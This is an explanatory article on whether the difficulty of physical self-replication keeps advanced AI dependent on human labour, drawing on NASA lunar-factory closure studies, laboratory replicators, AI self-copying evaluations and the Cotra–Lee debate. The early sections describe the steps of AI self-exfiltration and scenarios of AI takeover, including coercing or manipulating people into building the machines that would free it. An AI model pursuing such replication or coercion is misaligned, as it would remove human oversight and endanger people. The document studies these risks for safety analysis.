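# Whether the difficulty of self-replication would keep advanced AI dependent on humans for a time

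## What it would mean for AI to stop needing people

AI software runs on equipment that people build, power and repair. Specialists keep chip factories running, crews maintain the power stations that supply data centres, and miners dig up the raw materials for both. An AI system that could match people at every kind of thinking would still need people or machines to do this physical work. Researchers who study the long-term risks of AI are interested in how long it would depend on people for this work, because an AI system that cannot keep its own power on without human help has a practical reason to leave humans alive and working.

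Self-replication can mean two different processes. In digital copying, an AI's software is copied onto computers that already exist. A model is a large file of numbers, together with some ordinary programs that run it, and it can be copied like any other file. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* (2026) reports that the research group Palisade Research used a model of about 119 gigabytes in one copying experiment. At one gigabit a second, a file of that size takes about sixteen minutes to cross a network. Physical self-replication, in which a set of machines makes a complete working copy of itself from raw materials, is a much larger undertaking. To copy a chip factory, for example, somebody has to put up another building, install the equipment and get it to work.

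AI models have quickly become better at copying themselves in tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on eleven simplified copying tasks. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time by summer 2025. AISI thought success in real conditions was unlikely. By October 2026, some models could complete the whole process in simplified evaluations, according to *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic. Zhou and Freeman also reported that copies spreading across cheap household devices might double in number within days.

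None of this bears on the physical problem of making computers. *RepliBench* (2025), the set of tests from which AISI drew its tasks, divides digital copying into obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's file, installing it on a computer and staying there. Each step requires a computer that somebody has already made and plugged in. A model that passed every test would have more copies of itself without adding to the world's supply of chips. The household devices in Zhou and Freeman's study add to the machines a model might run on, but a television box is also made in a factory, and when it fails, the copy on it stops.

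### A self-sufficient AI population

The most exact account of full independence comes from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), an essay for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, describes a population made up of AI systems, the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. The population is self-sufficient if the AI systems could go on copying themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. This test removes all human labour, including small contributions that are easy to overlook, such as those of a worker who moves parts between machines in an almost fully automated factory.

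Cotra offered this milestone as an alternative to "artificial general intelligence", which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". People who accept that definition can still disagree about whether a given model meets it. The commentator Dean Ball thought that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 more or less did. Cotra disagreed, citing as one example its inability to run a vending machine at a profit. Whether machines would keep running and multiplying in a world without people is less open to interpretation, although nobody is going to test it.

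The machines would first have to keep themselves running. Equipment wears out, so robots would have to maintain and eventually replace the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. Cotra compares this to the way a living body constantly repairs itself.

At first, AI systems could multiply without building anything. They could fit more copies onto the same chips by training smaller models to imitate larger ones or by making their code more efficient. Cotra expects such savings to run out eventually, after which more copies would require more hardware. Robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, construct buildings for the finished chips and add new sources of power.

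AI would need this chain to maintain its population as well as to expand, because chips fail. A population that could repair power lines but not make chips would shrink as its processors failed. Stocks of spares might sustain it for years, but it would still depend on what people had left behind, and it would not meet Cotra's definition.

The word "indefinitely" adds further requirements. To keep growing by orders of magnitude, the population would have to find new sources of energy and raw materials as old ones ran out, cope with heat and pollution from its own industry, and protect itself against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. Cotra concludes that it would need to make scientific discoveries well beyond what humans have achieved. This is arguably a stricter standard than the question of dependence requires. An AI population that could run mines,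 power stations and chip factories for thirty years without help would have no pressing need for people during that time, even if it later failed.

### Why the unit is a network of factories

Physical self-replication would require a whole industrial network that makes every kind of machine it uses. A robot that assembles another robot still needs motors, batteries, sensors and chips. Most of these come from different plants, and the machines in those plants come from other plants again. A lithography machine, for example, prints circuits but cannot produce another lithography machine. Engineers use the term "closure" for the share of its own parts, materials, energy and instructions that such a system supplies.

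It is hard to say where the network ends. The problem came up in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine Asterisk between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI and has long covered robotics. Their interviewer, Clara Collier, observed that chips depend on ores, transport and many thousands of components further up the supply chain, and that she could not easily separate the things AI needs from the rest of the economy. Chip-makers have an obvious incentive to automate their own plants, but the incentive may be much weaker for the maker of an obscure part that those plants need.

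Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would do most of this work, so nobody would have to automate each component separately. She compared this to language models, which learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time because their training covered a very broad range of text. She expects mining, construction and repair to follow a similar pattern once robots learn from a broad enough range of physical tasks.

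Lee doubted that the last fraction of the work would go so easily. Robots might do 99 percent of a job and still need a person on site for the rest. If the network needs a resource from a mine in Chile, someone must be at that mine. He also pointed to tacit knowledge, which experienced workers have but have never written down. Lee thought it quite possible that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI systems on much of this knowledge because it is profitable, and that sufficiently capable systems could recover the rest by reading and by trial and error.

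Neither Lee nor Cotra bases the argument on measurements. Lee said he did not know the semiconductor industry well enough to have a strong view, and Cotra's answer assumes that robots will gain a broad range of skills, which she expects but cannot yet point to. Lee's examples do show where the difficulty would lie, because a network of this kind can stop if a single input is missing. But a network that served only machines could leave out much of the present economy. It would not need farms, clothing or hospitals, and it could redesign a product to avoid a component that was hard to make.

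### Capability and deployment

Unlike many definitions of advanced AI, Cotra's depends on what people have built and handed over to AI systems, as well as on what those systems can do. She describes AI systems that could run the whole industrial chain if they had the robots, in a world where humans still build and maintain the power plants. If all humans died, those systems might not be able to build robots quickly enough to save the grid, although Cotra allows that they might find some ingenious way to survive.

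She regards this as an advantage of the definition, since she expects the gap between capability and deployment to be short. She thinks regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by at most a couple of years. The industry sells little directly to consumers, is lightly regulated and is keen to automate itself, and AI companies could take over slower parts of the supply chain. She also supposes that earlier AI systems will already be working throughout that chain, so newer ones could replace them.

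Lee's experience of reporting on robots suggests otherwise. Six years before the conversation, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch along the pavement at four miles an hour. They worked, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still far from everywhere, and Lee suspects that repairs, human upkeep and thin profit margins held them back. Chip-making is much more lucrative than delivering lunch, so the comparison may overstate the delay, but it does show that a machine can work well for years without spreading very far. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that supports AI safety research, treats the matter as unsettled, and asked in a 2026 research note whether regulation, logistics or supply chains could open a meaningful gap between capability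 and deployment in the parts of industry that AI would need.

The length of that gap largely determines the period of dependence, the time between AI matching people at cognitive work and no longer needing them for physical work. It may be hard to tell when this period has ended. Cotra expects an ambiguous stretch in which robots are common and AI does most of the research, but people still do scattered tasks throughout the chain and nobody is sure how easily they could be replaced.

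### Degrees of dependence

There are many intermediate states between complete reliance on people and none. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra graded them by how much output an industry would lose if all the people left it. In every major sector, the loss today is 100 percent. Farm machinery has multiplied harvests many times over, but if nobody could do farm work, the tractors would stand idle and there would be no harvest.

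In Cotra's terms, a sector reaches adequacy when machines can first produce something in it by themselves, however little. It reaches parity when removing the AI systems would do more damage than removing the people, and supremacy when removing the people would raise output, as in chess, where a human partner already adds nothing to a strong program. Cotra applies these grades to AI production, which covers chips, chip factories, the firms that equip them, power plants and everything else that goes into making and running AI. Adequacy in AI production is far short of supremacy but close to bare self-sufficiency, provided that machines make new equipment at least as fast as the old equipment fails.

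The other way to measure dependence is by the number of people AI systems need. In the conversation with Lee, Cotra proposed tracking whether an AI population needs a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. The number matters for security because AI systems that needed millions of workers would require the cooperation of something like a whole society, whereas systems that needed only a few thousand might be able to coerce them or find enough volunteers.

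The kind of people AI relies on also matters. A chip factory today relies on specialists who would be hard to replace. Cotra and Lee discussed a weaker form of reliance, AI-directed human labour, in which people without special training wear cameras and earpieces and follow an AI system's instructions. Lee thought this would become possible in principle a decade or more before robots could do everything people do. However, he put the number of workers in the tens of millions, while Cotra could imagine thousands.

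The two scales can rank networks differently, because a network that needs fewer people may depend on them more. Suppose a network needed only a thousand people, all doing work no machine could do, such as repairing one critical type of equipment. Without them, production would eventually fall to nothing, as it would now. Another network might employ a million people and lose a quarter of its output if they left. The smaller workforce would still be easier to capture.

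### Three questions about the dependence

One question is whether a network of machines can reproduce itself without human labour. Living things reproduce themselves, so physics permits some form of self-replication. It is much less clear how far machines made of steel, motors and silicon chips can do the same, and how much outside help they would need. A second question is how long AI would continue to need people, which depends on the pace of robotics and construction as well as on whether such self-replication is possible. Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years.

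It is unclear whether this dependence would protect people while it lasts. Coefficient Giving called self-sufficiency a prerequisite for any durable AI takeover, reasoning that an AI system that harms the people who maintain it undermines its own survival. It credited the argument to Cotra, but she makes a narrower claim, that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they killed the last human, or they would die too. She considers it plausible that they could take over the world and keep control while people still did essential physical work for them. They might also manipulate or coerce people into building the machines that would make them independent.

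Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems, could therefore come during the period of dependence. Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and was previously head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, describes a takeover of this kind in his lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems make the decisions on Earth as humans do now and nobody can stop them. He thinks many people would probably die, but his definition does not require it. He sees a high risk of such a takeover within three years, which is sooner than even Cotra expects AI to become self-sufficient. As he says, this estimate is a personal judgement with no quantitative model behind it. Coefficient Giving has also asked whether people could strengthen AI's reliance on them, which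 would help only if that reliance gave them some real power to refuse.

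## Theory and paper designs: what a machine must do to copy itself

The mathematician John von Neumann showed in the late 1940s and early 1950s that no law of logic prevents a machine from building a copy of itself. Sceptics had argued that cars cannot make the assembly line that builds them, so machines might only be able to make things simpler than themselves. A machine would also seem to need a complete description of itself, and because that description would be part of the machine, it would have to include a description of itself, and so on forever. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a summer study that also designed a self-replicating factory for the Moon, lists these objections and explains how von Neumann's scheme avoids them.

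### Von Neumann's scheme

The machine has a constructor, a copier, a controller and a description. The constructor can build anything that consists of a known set of parts, if it has instructions. The copier duplicates instructions. The controller runs the other two in the right order. The description is a tape with instructions for building a constructor, a copier and a controller. Reproduction takes three steps:

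1. The controller feeds the tape to the constructor, which builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
2. The controller feeds the same tape to the copier, which duplicates it without carrying out the instructions.
3. The controller puts the duplicate tape into the new machine and switches it on.

The machine uses the tape twice, once as instructions and once as an object to copy. Because the machine copies the tape, the tape does not have to describe itself, which would require an endless series of descriptions. The offspring does not have to be simpler than the parent, since the constructor builds whatever the tape specifies.

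Von Neumann first imagined this as a physical machine in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part, checks it against the tape, and either joins it to the growing copy or throws it back. He described this version only informally. To get a proof, he moved to a grid of squares, as the mathematician Stan Ulam had suggested. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its four neighbours. Von Neumann designed a pattern on this grid that works as a computer and can extend an arm into blank squares. The arm can create any passive pattern specified in the machine's memory, including a duplicate of the whole machine.

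The proof leaves out almost everything that makes manufacturing difficult. Squares on the grid have no mass and never wear out, and a blank one turns into a working component when it receives the right signals. In the physical version, the parts float past already finished. NASA notes that self-replication becomes trivial if the parts are complicated enough. A robot could "reproduce" by putting a fuse into an otherwise complete second robot, but somebody else would have done nearly all the work of building it.

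Living cells follow much the same procedure without being supplied with finished parts. A cell reads its DNA to make proteins, which form its structure and run its chemistry. It copies the DNA in a separate step, then divides, with a copy in each half. Bacteria can do this on sugar and mineral salts, but that is little help for copying a factory, because a cell assembles itself from molecules that drift together in water. It does not have to mine ore, cast metal or fit a bearing to a shaft, and nobody knows how to grow an electric motor or a computer chip in the same way.

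### Closure

For machines made of metal and silicon, the important question is where the spare parts come from. The engineering section of the NASA report, *Feasibility*, assesses closure separately for matter, energy and information. A system has matter closure if it can do all the materials processing needed to build itself. It has energy closure if it can generate enough power in the right form, and information closure if it can direct the whole process. A closed system can still take in sunlight and ore, as long as nobody has to process them first.

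A factory has parts closure if it can make every part it contains, down to the last screw. Without parts closure, it cannot fully replicate itself.

Besides having the right machines, the factory must make enough of each part and make them quickly enough. Suppose it contains 10,000 ball bearings. If none of its machines can make a bearing, it lacks qualitative closure. If it can make bearings but its ore holds enough chromium for only 6,000, it lacks quantitative closure. If it can make all 10,000 but needs thirty years to do so, while everything else takes one year, it lacks what *Feasibility* calls throughput closure, and each copy will take thirty years.

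Adding a machine to make a missing part tends to create a need for other new parts. A machine that grinds bearings, for example, has parts of its own, and the factory must be able to make those too. The list of parts stops growing only if each kind of part requires, on average, less than one new kind. If a design starts with 1,000 kinds and each requires half a new one, each round of additions is half the size of the last, and the list ends at 2,000. If each kind requires 0.9 new ones, the list ends at 10,000, and at 0.99 it ends at 100,000.

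Georg von Tiesenhausen, a NASA engineer who worked on the study, and his colleague W. Darbro argued that the list must be finite. Taking apart all existing machines would yield a finite number of parts, and a finite number of operations is enough to make them. This is true, but a finite list can still be very long. *Feasibility* states that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown.

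### What a small gap costs

Several studies of space manufacturing from around 1980 concluded that a factory could supply 90 to 96 percent of what it needed. Engineers called the rest "vitamin parts", because the factory needs them only in small amounts but cannot do without them. *Feasibility* gives microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as examples.

Even a small percentage of imported parts becomes a large quantity when a system grows exponentially. A 100-ton seed with 96 percent closure by mass that doubles every year would reach 102,400 tons after ten doublings, 102,300 of them new machinery. Imported parts would make up 4 percent of the new machinery, or about 4,100 tons, which is forty-one times the mass of the original seed. Half of them would have to arrive in the tenth year.

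Now suppose the outside supplier can send no more than 100 tons a year. The system doubles as before for five years. In the sixth year it needs 128 tons of imported parts and gets 100, which is enough for 2,500 tons of new machinery. From then on it adds 2,500 tons every year. Growth is now linear, and the system takes about forty-five years instead of ten to reach 102,400 tons. In general, the amount of new machinery that imports can support is the tonnage of imports divided by the missing share.

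| Closure by mass | Imports needed for ten doublings of a 100-ton seed | New machinery per year from 100 tons of imports |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30,690 tons | 333 tons |
| 90% | 10,230 tons | 1,000 tons |
| 96% | 4,092 tons | 2,500 tons |
| 99% | 1,023 tons | 10,000 tons |
| 100% | none | no limit from imports |

Whoever supplies the last few percent therefore controls how fast the system can grow, and could halt its growth by withholding them, unless the system had stockpiled them. Closure by mass can also overstate how close a system is to independence, because a system that makes 99 percent of its own mass cannot produce a working copy without outside help if the missing 1 percent consists of all the computer chips.

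### Replacing what wears out

The machines in this example last forever, but real machines fail, and a population of them grows only if new machines are made faster than old ones break down. Each machine must therefore make, on average, more than one copy of itself before it fails. For a machine that lasts twenty years, one copy a year is more than enough. If each copy takes fifty years, the population dies out, even if the machines can make every part they need.

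Since machines wear out, a cap on imports also limits how large the system can grow. With 100 tons of imports a year and machines that last twenty years, the system in the example would stop growing at 50,000 tons, because the 2,500 tons it built each year would only replace what wore out.

Repair can extend a machine's life, but repair equipment wears out too. Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* makes this point about spacecraft that would have to survive for tens of thousands of years between stars. According to the article, engineers have almost no data on machines that have run for more than about fifty years, and the longest-running example, the Voyager probes, has survived with the help of backup systems and with instruments switched off. A factory on Earth or the Moon would not have to wait so long to make its first copy, but it would still have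 to replace its repair robots, and the machines that make their parts, before they failed.

### NASA's lunar factory

NASA became interested in self-replication because of the cost of launching equipment. In 1979 one of its working groups considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting from 100 tons of machinery. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, report that the group estimated an ordinary factory would need 6,000 years, while one that could copy itself would need less than twenty. NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, then pressed the 1980 summer study to look at full self-replication. Four of the study's members, Rodger Cliff, Robert Freitas, Richard Laing and von Tiesenhausen, formed a team to do so.

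Their more detailed design begins with a 100-ton seed, very roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. Robots would spend a year unpacking it into a circular factory 120 metres across, which would then expand outwards. *Feasibility* gives estimated masses for its main systems:

| System | Task | Mass (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Paving robots | Melt soil into basalt slabs for the floor | 12 |
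| Mining robots | Dig, haul and level soil | 4.4 |
| Chemical plant | Separate soil into elements and make reagents | 15.3–76.4 |
| Parts fabrication | Cast, cut and finish parts | 0.1–20 |
| Assembly and repair | Store parts, build machines, carry out repairs | 6.1–7.2 |
| Computer | Direct the factory | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | Supply power | 22 |
| Navigation beacons | Guide robots outside the factory | 1 |
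| Total | | 63–146 |

The factory was supposed to produce another 100 tons of its own components every working year. The team picked one year as a reasonable trial value, rather than deriving it from the design, and then estimated what equipment the factory would need to achieve it. *Feasibility* also counts two calendar years for every working year in its summary of growth.

The factory's projected output depends heavily on how the machines cooperate. If each factory builds only its own copy, the number of factories doubles each working year, and output after eighteen working years is about 13 million tons a year. The team also worked out a faster case, in which all existing factories join in building the next one. Two factories finish a third in half the time, three finish a fourth in a third of the time, and so on. The total then grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year, and output after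 eighteen working years is almost 3.7 billion tons a year, roughly what the team took to be the industrial output of the whole world. This is about 280 times the output in the first case, but it requires every machine to be useful in every new project.

#### Designing around the soil

The team studied the supply of materials most closely. It measured difficulty by the extraction ratio, the number of kilograms of soil the factory must process for each kilogram of new machinery. For a single element, this is the element's share of the machinery divided by its share of the soil, adjusted for what the process fails to recover. The Moon's dark plains, for example, contain about 14 parts per million of copper. If machinery were 1 percent copper and the plant recovered 93 percent of the copper in the soil, as the team assumed it would, each kilogram of machinery would require about 750 kilograms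 of soil. Because the same soil also yields other elements, the ratio for the whole factory is the highest ratio for any single element.

American industry commonly uses 84 elements. A lunar plant that extracted all of them would take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself, according to an appendix to the study, *LMF Chemical Processing Sector* (LMF stands for Lunar Manufacturing Facility). Few machines would last long enough to meet the wear condition if copying took that long.

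The team therefore simplified the machinery to suit the soil. To list the materials the factory would need, they started with those in the machinery, added the chemicals for producing them, then the chemicals for producing those, until there was nothing new to add. The list has only 18 elements, including iron, aluminium, silicon and oxygen, plus some minerals and process chemicals. It does not include copper, so the factory would cut its wire from aluminium sheet. The simpler machinery reduced the extraction ratio to 40, so a 100-ton factory would process 4,000 tons of soil a year.

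Hydrogen was the tightest constraint. The plant could recover about 200 kilograms a year and needed it for water, ammonia and several acids. After a 5 percent allowance for losses, the planned uses took up all of it. According to the appendix, a major leak could put the factory in serious jeopardy. Its suggested remedies include slower replication, better soil and small shipments of hydrogen from Earth.

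A separate calculation in *Feasibility* shows the same pattern. Depending on the design, extraction ratios of 2 to 14 supply more than 90 percent of the required materials. Complete closure requires a ratio of 45 for the simplified factory, slightly above the ratio the chemical plant was designed for, and 2,984 for a factory that uses 84 elements. The last few percent therefore account for most of the digging, and the team thought importing 5 to 10 percent from Earth might well be cheaper.

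#### A million parts

The case for parts closure is weaker. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, another appendix, estimates that the seed would contain about a million parts of perhaps a thousand kinds. Industry then used some 300 fabrication techniques, but the team judged that four would be enough: casting in plaster moulds, depositing metal from vapour, extruding fibres and cutting with lasers. A casting robot would have to shape a mould every thirty seconds to finish a copy within a year.

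To demonstrate closure, the team would have had to list every part and show that the factory could make it in the right quantity. According to the appendix, this would take tens of thousands of hours of work even for a very simple system. The entire summer study, which included three other teams, took about 10,000. Instead, the team took a general list of machine components, such as bolts, shafts, springs and pipes, and argued that its four processes could make each type. The argument is reasonable for simple parts like bolts, but the list contains no electronic components.

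The plan included a plant to make electronics on the Moon, so on paper the factory would have needed nothing from Earth after the seed arrived. The team said it had shown this to be plausible, but called its numbers crude estimates. The study dealt with the electronics plant separately and gave inconsistent masses for it. The summary of masses lists 3 tons in brackets, and the lower total of 63 tons is correct only without them. The appendix on parts gives 7 tons.

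It also proposed a series of demonstrations. In phase A, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from ready-made parts, and the copy would then do the same. In phase B, the robot would also build other useful things. In phase C, it would receive only metal bars, sheets and ingots and would have to make every part, including those of the machines that make parts. Phase D would start from natural soil and ore. Each step removes some of the help that von Neumann's imaginary machine received. NASA never funded the programme. Researchers have since built simple machines that assemble copies of themselves from prefabricated modules, roughly as in phase A.

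### Starting below full closure

In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016), Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues at NASA's Kennedy Space Center proposed a way to avoid launching a complete factory. They would begin with machines that cannot replicate themselves and have each generation build a more capable one. In their model, this requires landing as little as 12 tons of equipment on the Moon over about twenty years, or 41 tons if the industry expands as fast as possible.

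The first shipment weighs 7.7 tons and includes excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, 3D printers and three humanoid robots that people on Earth would control remotely. These machines would make a cruder second generation out of poor alloys, which would weigh two and a half times as much for the same capability. The next steps would add better metals, plastics and simple electrical components. The third generation could build circuit boards but would still import the chips. The fourth would build lithography machines, and the fifth would use them to make chips. By the sixth generation, the industry would make everything itself and run with almost no supervision. It would then have 156 tons of equipment and 60 humanoid robots, or as much as 40,000 tons and 100,000 robots in the fast version.

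Metzger and colleagues expected specialised sites to trade with each other, whereas the 1980 team wanted all of this in one place. They pointed out that neither a company nor an animal species reproduces in isolation. One laboratory might make chips for the entire Moon. In this respect the plan is closer to the industrial network that Cotra and Lee argued about than to a single self-copying machine.

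The model also shows why a growing industry cannot keep importing its electronics. The electronics in the first shipment weigh about 390 kilograms, 5 percent of the total. At the same proportion, an industry of 40,000 tons would contain 2,000 tons of electronics, nearly fifty times the mass of everything the fast plan launches. Metzger and colleagues found that within a few decades the chips alone would become too expensive to send.

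The plan is weakest on how the industry would move from importing chips to making them. The model is a spreadsheet that tracks mass, energy and production time. The share of electronics made on the Moon is an input, set at 90, 95, 99 and finally 100 percent over the last four generations, and the model does not include the machines, chemicals and skills needed to reach those percentages. The plan sets aside 80 tons of construction equipment and 10 tons of metal for dust-free laboratories, and relies on robots eventually building lithography machines as easily as people do. Metzger and colleagues suggested that if the robots fell short, the industry could grow more slowly to keep imports affordable.

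Other results are also sensitive to the assumptions. In the model, each printer makes 0.5 kilograms of parts an hour, while commercial printers of the time managed 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms. At the commercial speed, a generation could take ten years to build the next, although the authors thought that casting would be faster than printing for many parts. If solar power is available 40 percent of the time instead of 70 percent, growth falls more than tenfold. If the robots work at a third of the expected speed, the launched mass doubles to about 83 tons, unless a delay of six to eight years is acceptable. The estimate excludes the cost of developing the technology and employing people to operate the machines from Earth.

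### Why designers leave out the electronics

Designs that stay close to existing technology usually bring their chips from Earth. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, set out to design a spacecraft of less than 100 kilograms that could copy itself with current or near-term equipment. They concluded that it could make 70 percent of its mass from materials in space. It would carry microchips and other microelectronics, partly because a machine that prints electronics weighs more than 100 kilograms on its own. Without further deliveries, such a probe could have only as many descendants as it had brought chips for.

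Designers who worry about launch costs have an obvious reason to ship chips from Earth. Chips are light, so importing them costs little at first and has only a small effect on closure by mass. Making them on site would require much more equipment and material. In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?*, Ellery estimates that a modern chip foundry costs about 10 billion dollars and uses around thirty physical and chemical processes, which need large stocks of reagents. A casting robot can make hundreds of kinds of part with one process and a collection of moulds, whereas a chip plant needs a long sequence of processes to make any chip at all and depends on suppliers of specialised equipment and very pure chemicals.

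Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Canada, considers a foundry "totally infeasible" as part of a self-replicating system. His later paper *Is In Situ Electronics Fabrication Feasible on the Moon?* (2022) also rules out making transistors on the Moon. He would instead use vacuum tubes, the glass components that controlled current in early computers, because their nickel, tungsten and glass could come from lunar materials. Elsewhere he estimates that ten basic materials could cover every function of a robotic spacecraft, with a few reagents such as salt imported from Earth.

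Ellery expects the rest of the machine to follow from the electric motor, since 3D printers, lathes, drills, pumps and rovers are largely arrangements of motors. In his early attempts, one design with printed plastic parts had too much friction, and a printed steel core had connections between its layers that would let stray currents through. Someone still had to wind the coils and assemble the motor. By 2022 he was more confident. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* states that his group had printed electric motors and that self-replicating machines are feasible. For the electronics, however, it claims only to have identified a way to print neural-network circuits, which falls short of a working computer. In *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (2024), Ellery proposes a seed of 10 tonnes, a tenth of the NASA figure.

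Vacuum tubes might be good enough for machines that dig and weld, but not for advanced AI. A current AI processor contains tens of billions of transistors, and a tube computer of comparable power would be impractically large. A network that replaced chips with tubes could perhaps reproduce its robots, but the AI systems directing them would still run on a dwindling stock of processors. To sustain those systems, the network would need a chip industry or another kind of advanced computer that was easier to make.

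The designs' assumptions about control are more dated. In 2020, Borgue and Hein thought AI was too primitive to manage large-scale mining and manufacturing, and they left part of the probe's navigation to people on Earth. An earlier review they cite also named AI as the main limitation. The period of dependence begins, by definition, once AI can match people at this kind of thinking. Such AI would solve much of the problem of information closure, apart from any tacit knowledge it had failed to pick up, but the problem of making the parts would remain.

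### From the Moon to Earth

Replication should be easier on Earth. Geological processes have concentrated useful elements into ores. A typical copper ore is around half a percent copper, several hundred times the concentration in lunar soil, so a factory on Earth would have much less reason to do without copper. Hydrogen, the scarcest ingredient in the 1980 design, is available from any river. The equipment also doesn't have to be launched, so it doesn't need to fit into 10 or 100 tons, and a chip plant can be as big as necessary.

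Earth also already has a complete industrial base. *Feasibility* observes that the human economy as a whole passes the test of parts closure, because it contains machines that can make all its other machines. But it passes only when people operate, repair and supply the machines. AI systems on Earth could take over these human jobs one by one in the existing network, without having to invent a compact replicator.

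A factory on Earth would lose some of the Moon's advantages. The lunar factory has a natural vacuum for depositing metal, and its machines do not rust. Metzger and colleagues attribute the rapid growth in their model to free land, energy and raw materials, all of which already have owners on Earth.

The lunar designers could also order the last 5 percent from the human economy on Earth if it proved too difficult to make. A self-sufficient AI population would not have that option, because Cotra's definition supposes that everyone has died. The masses of 10, 12 and 100 tons are therefore poor guides to the size of a seed that could sustain AI on Earth. The smaller designs avoid advanced chips or make them only after years of imports, and the 1980 factory was to make the much simpler chips of its time. Nobody has worked out the smallest network that could produce modern processors without human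 labour. The present world economy is the only network known to produce them, and it sets only an upper limit on its size.

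## Machines that have partly copied themselves in the laboratory

Researchers have built replicators since the 1950s, but none both makes its own parts and assembles them. Most only assemble ready-made parts. The main exception, a 3D printer called RepRap, makes many of its own parts but needs a person to assemble them.

### Wooden blocks and toy trains

The geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son, the physicist Roger Penrose, built the first known physical replicator in 1957. Freitas and Merkle describe two kinds of plywood block, A and B, that slide along a track but cannot pass each other. If the track holds only single blocks, shaking it makes them collide but never join. If it also holds one linked pair, AB, collisions with that pair tilt the loose blocks so that they hook together as more AB pairs. A BA pair likewise produces only BA pairs. In a later design, a linked pair picked up two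 more units and then split into two pairs.

In 1958 Homer Jacobson of Brooklyn College did something similar with a model railway. Two kinds of self-propelled car, heads and tails, ran around a loop with several sidings. A head and tail parked on one siding detected the next free head, then the next free tail, and switched each onto the neighbouring siding. The new pair then repeated the process. Freitas and Merkle note that this continued until the cars or sidings ran out or something went wrong, and that the copying relied heavily on the track.

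Each head car also carried its instructions from the start, so the railway never copied a plan, a step that von Neumann's scheme requires. Jacobson designed a version that would punch the plan onto a blank card in the new train, but he apparently never built it. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of these early machines, quotes his description of his models as "simple assemblies of complex parts", whereas living things are complex assemblies of simple parts.

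### Robots that assemble modules

*Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) describes robots that also depended on complex parts. Each robot was a stack of fist-sized cubes, each split diagonally into halves that could swivel. Every cube contained a motor, electromagnets and a small processor, according to Science News Explores' *Machine Copy*. Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves* reports that a stack of four could build another stack of four in two and a half minutes by bending and turning. The robots drew power from contacts in the table and could copy themselves only while the experimenters kept supplying cubes, according to *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005). Hod Lipson, who led the laboratory, said using more cubes posed practical difficulties.

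Lipson's later group at Columbia University replaced the cubes with battery-powered bars. Each bar is 28 centimetres long, can stretch by about half, and has a magnet at each end that grips other magnets at a wide range of angles. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes how six separate bars joined into a flat figure, crawled off a ledge and folded into a pyramid with a triangular base. The pyramid then picked up a seventh bar as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster on a slope.

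The group came closest to replication when it used one of these seven-bar robots to help form another pyramid. The robot stood on a platform, reached down through a slot with its stick and lifted a flat arrangement of six bars until they could close up into a pyramid. This took about ten minutes. The group made 61 attempts while adjusting the set-up, and after the last adjustment three out of ten succeeded. The new pyramid was one bar short of a copy, although the earlier experiment had shown that a pyramid could pick up a seventh bar.

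A person steered the bars with a keyboard in all the physical experiments. Operator error, low batteries and lost Wi-Fi were common causes of failure. In 2,000 simulated runs with random movements, the bars formed the flat figure 44 percent of the time but never formed the pyramid. Wyder and colleagues nevertheless expect that random movement would eventually produce a pyramid. One robot also did a kind of repair by dropping a "dead" bar and picking up a replacement, though somebody has to make the replacement.

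### Clusters of frog cells

In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) took cells from early frog embryos and let them clump into balls of about 3,000 cells, which grew tiny beating hairs and began to swim. They then put twelve balls into a dish with about 60,000 loose cells. The balls pushed loose cells into heaps as they swam, and over five days heaps of at least fifty cells could grow into new swimming balls. No new swimming balls formed in dishes without parent balls.

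Each round took a week. People changed the liquid regularly to limit contamination, and moved the offspring to a fresh dish with more loose cells. The process stopped after one generation in four of the five trials, and after two in the fifth. The offspring became smaller and fewer each time, until they were too small to swim. Tripling the density of loose cells did not solve this, since it barely changed the size of the offspring.

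The group then used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that varies designs at random and keeps the best, to look for a better parent shape. It found a C shape that gathered larger heaps. People sculpted C-shaped parents by hand, and the best trial reached four generations. But the offspring were ordinary balls, so they did not inherit the improvement, and this line also died out.

### RepRap

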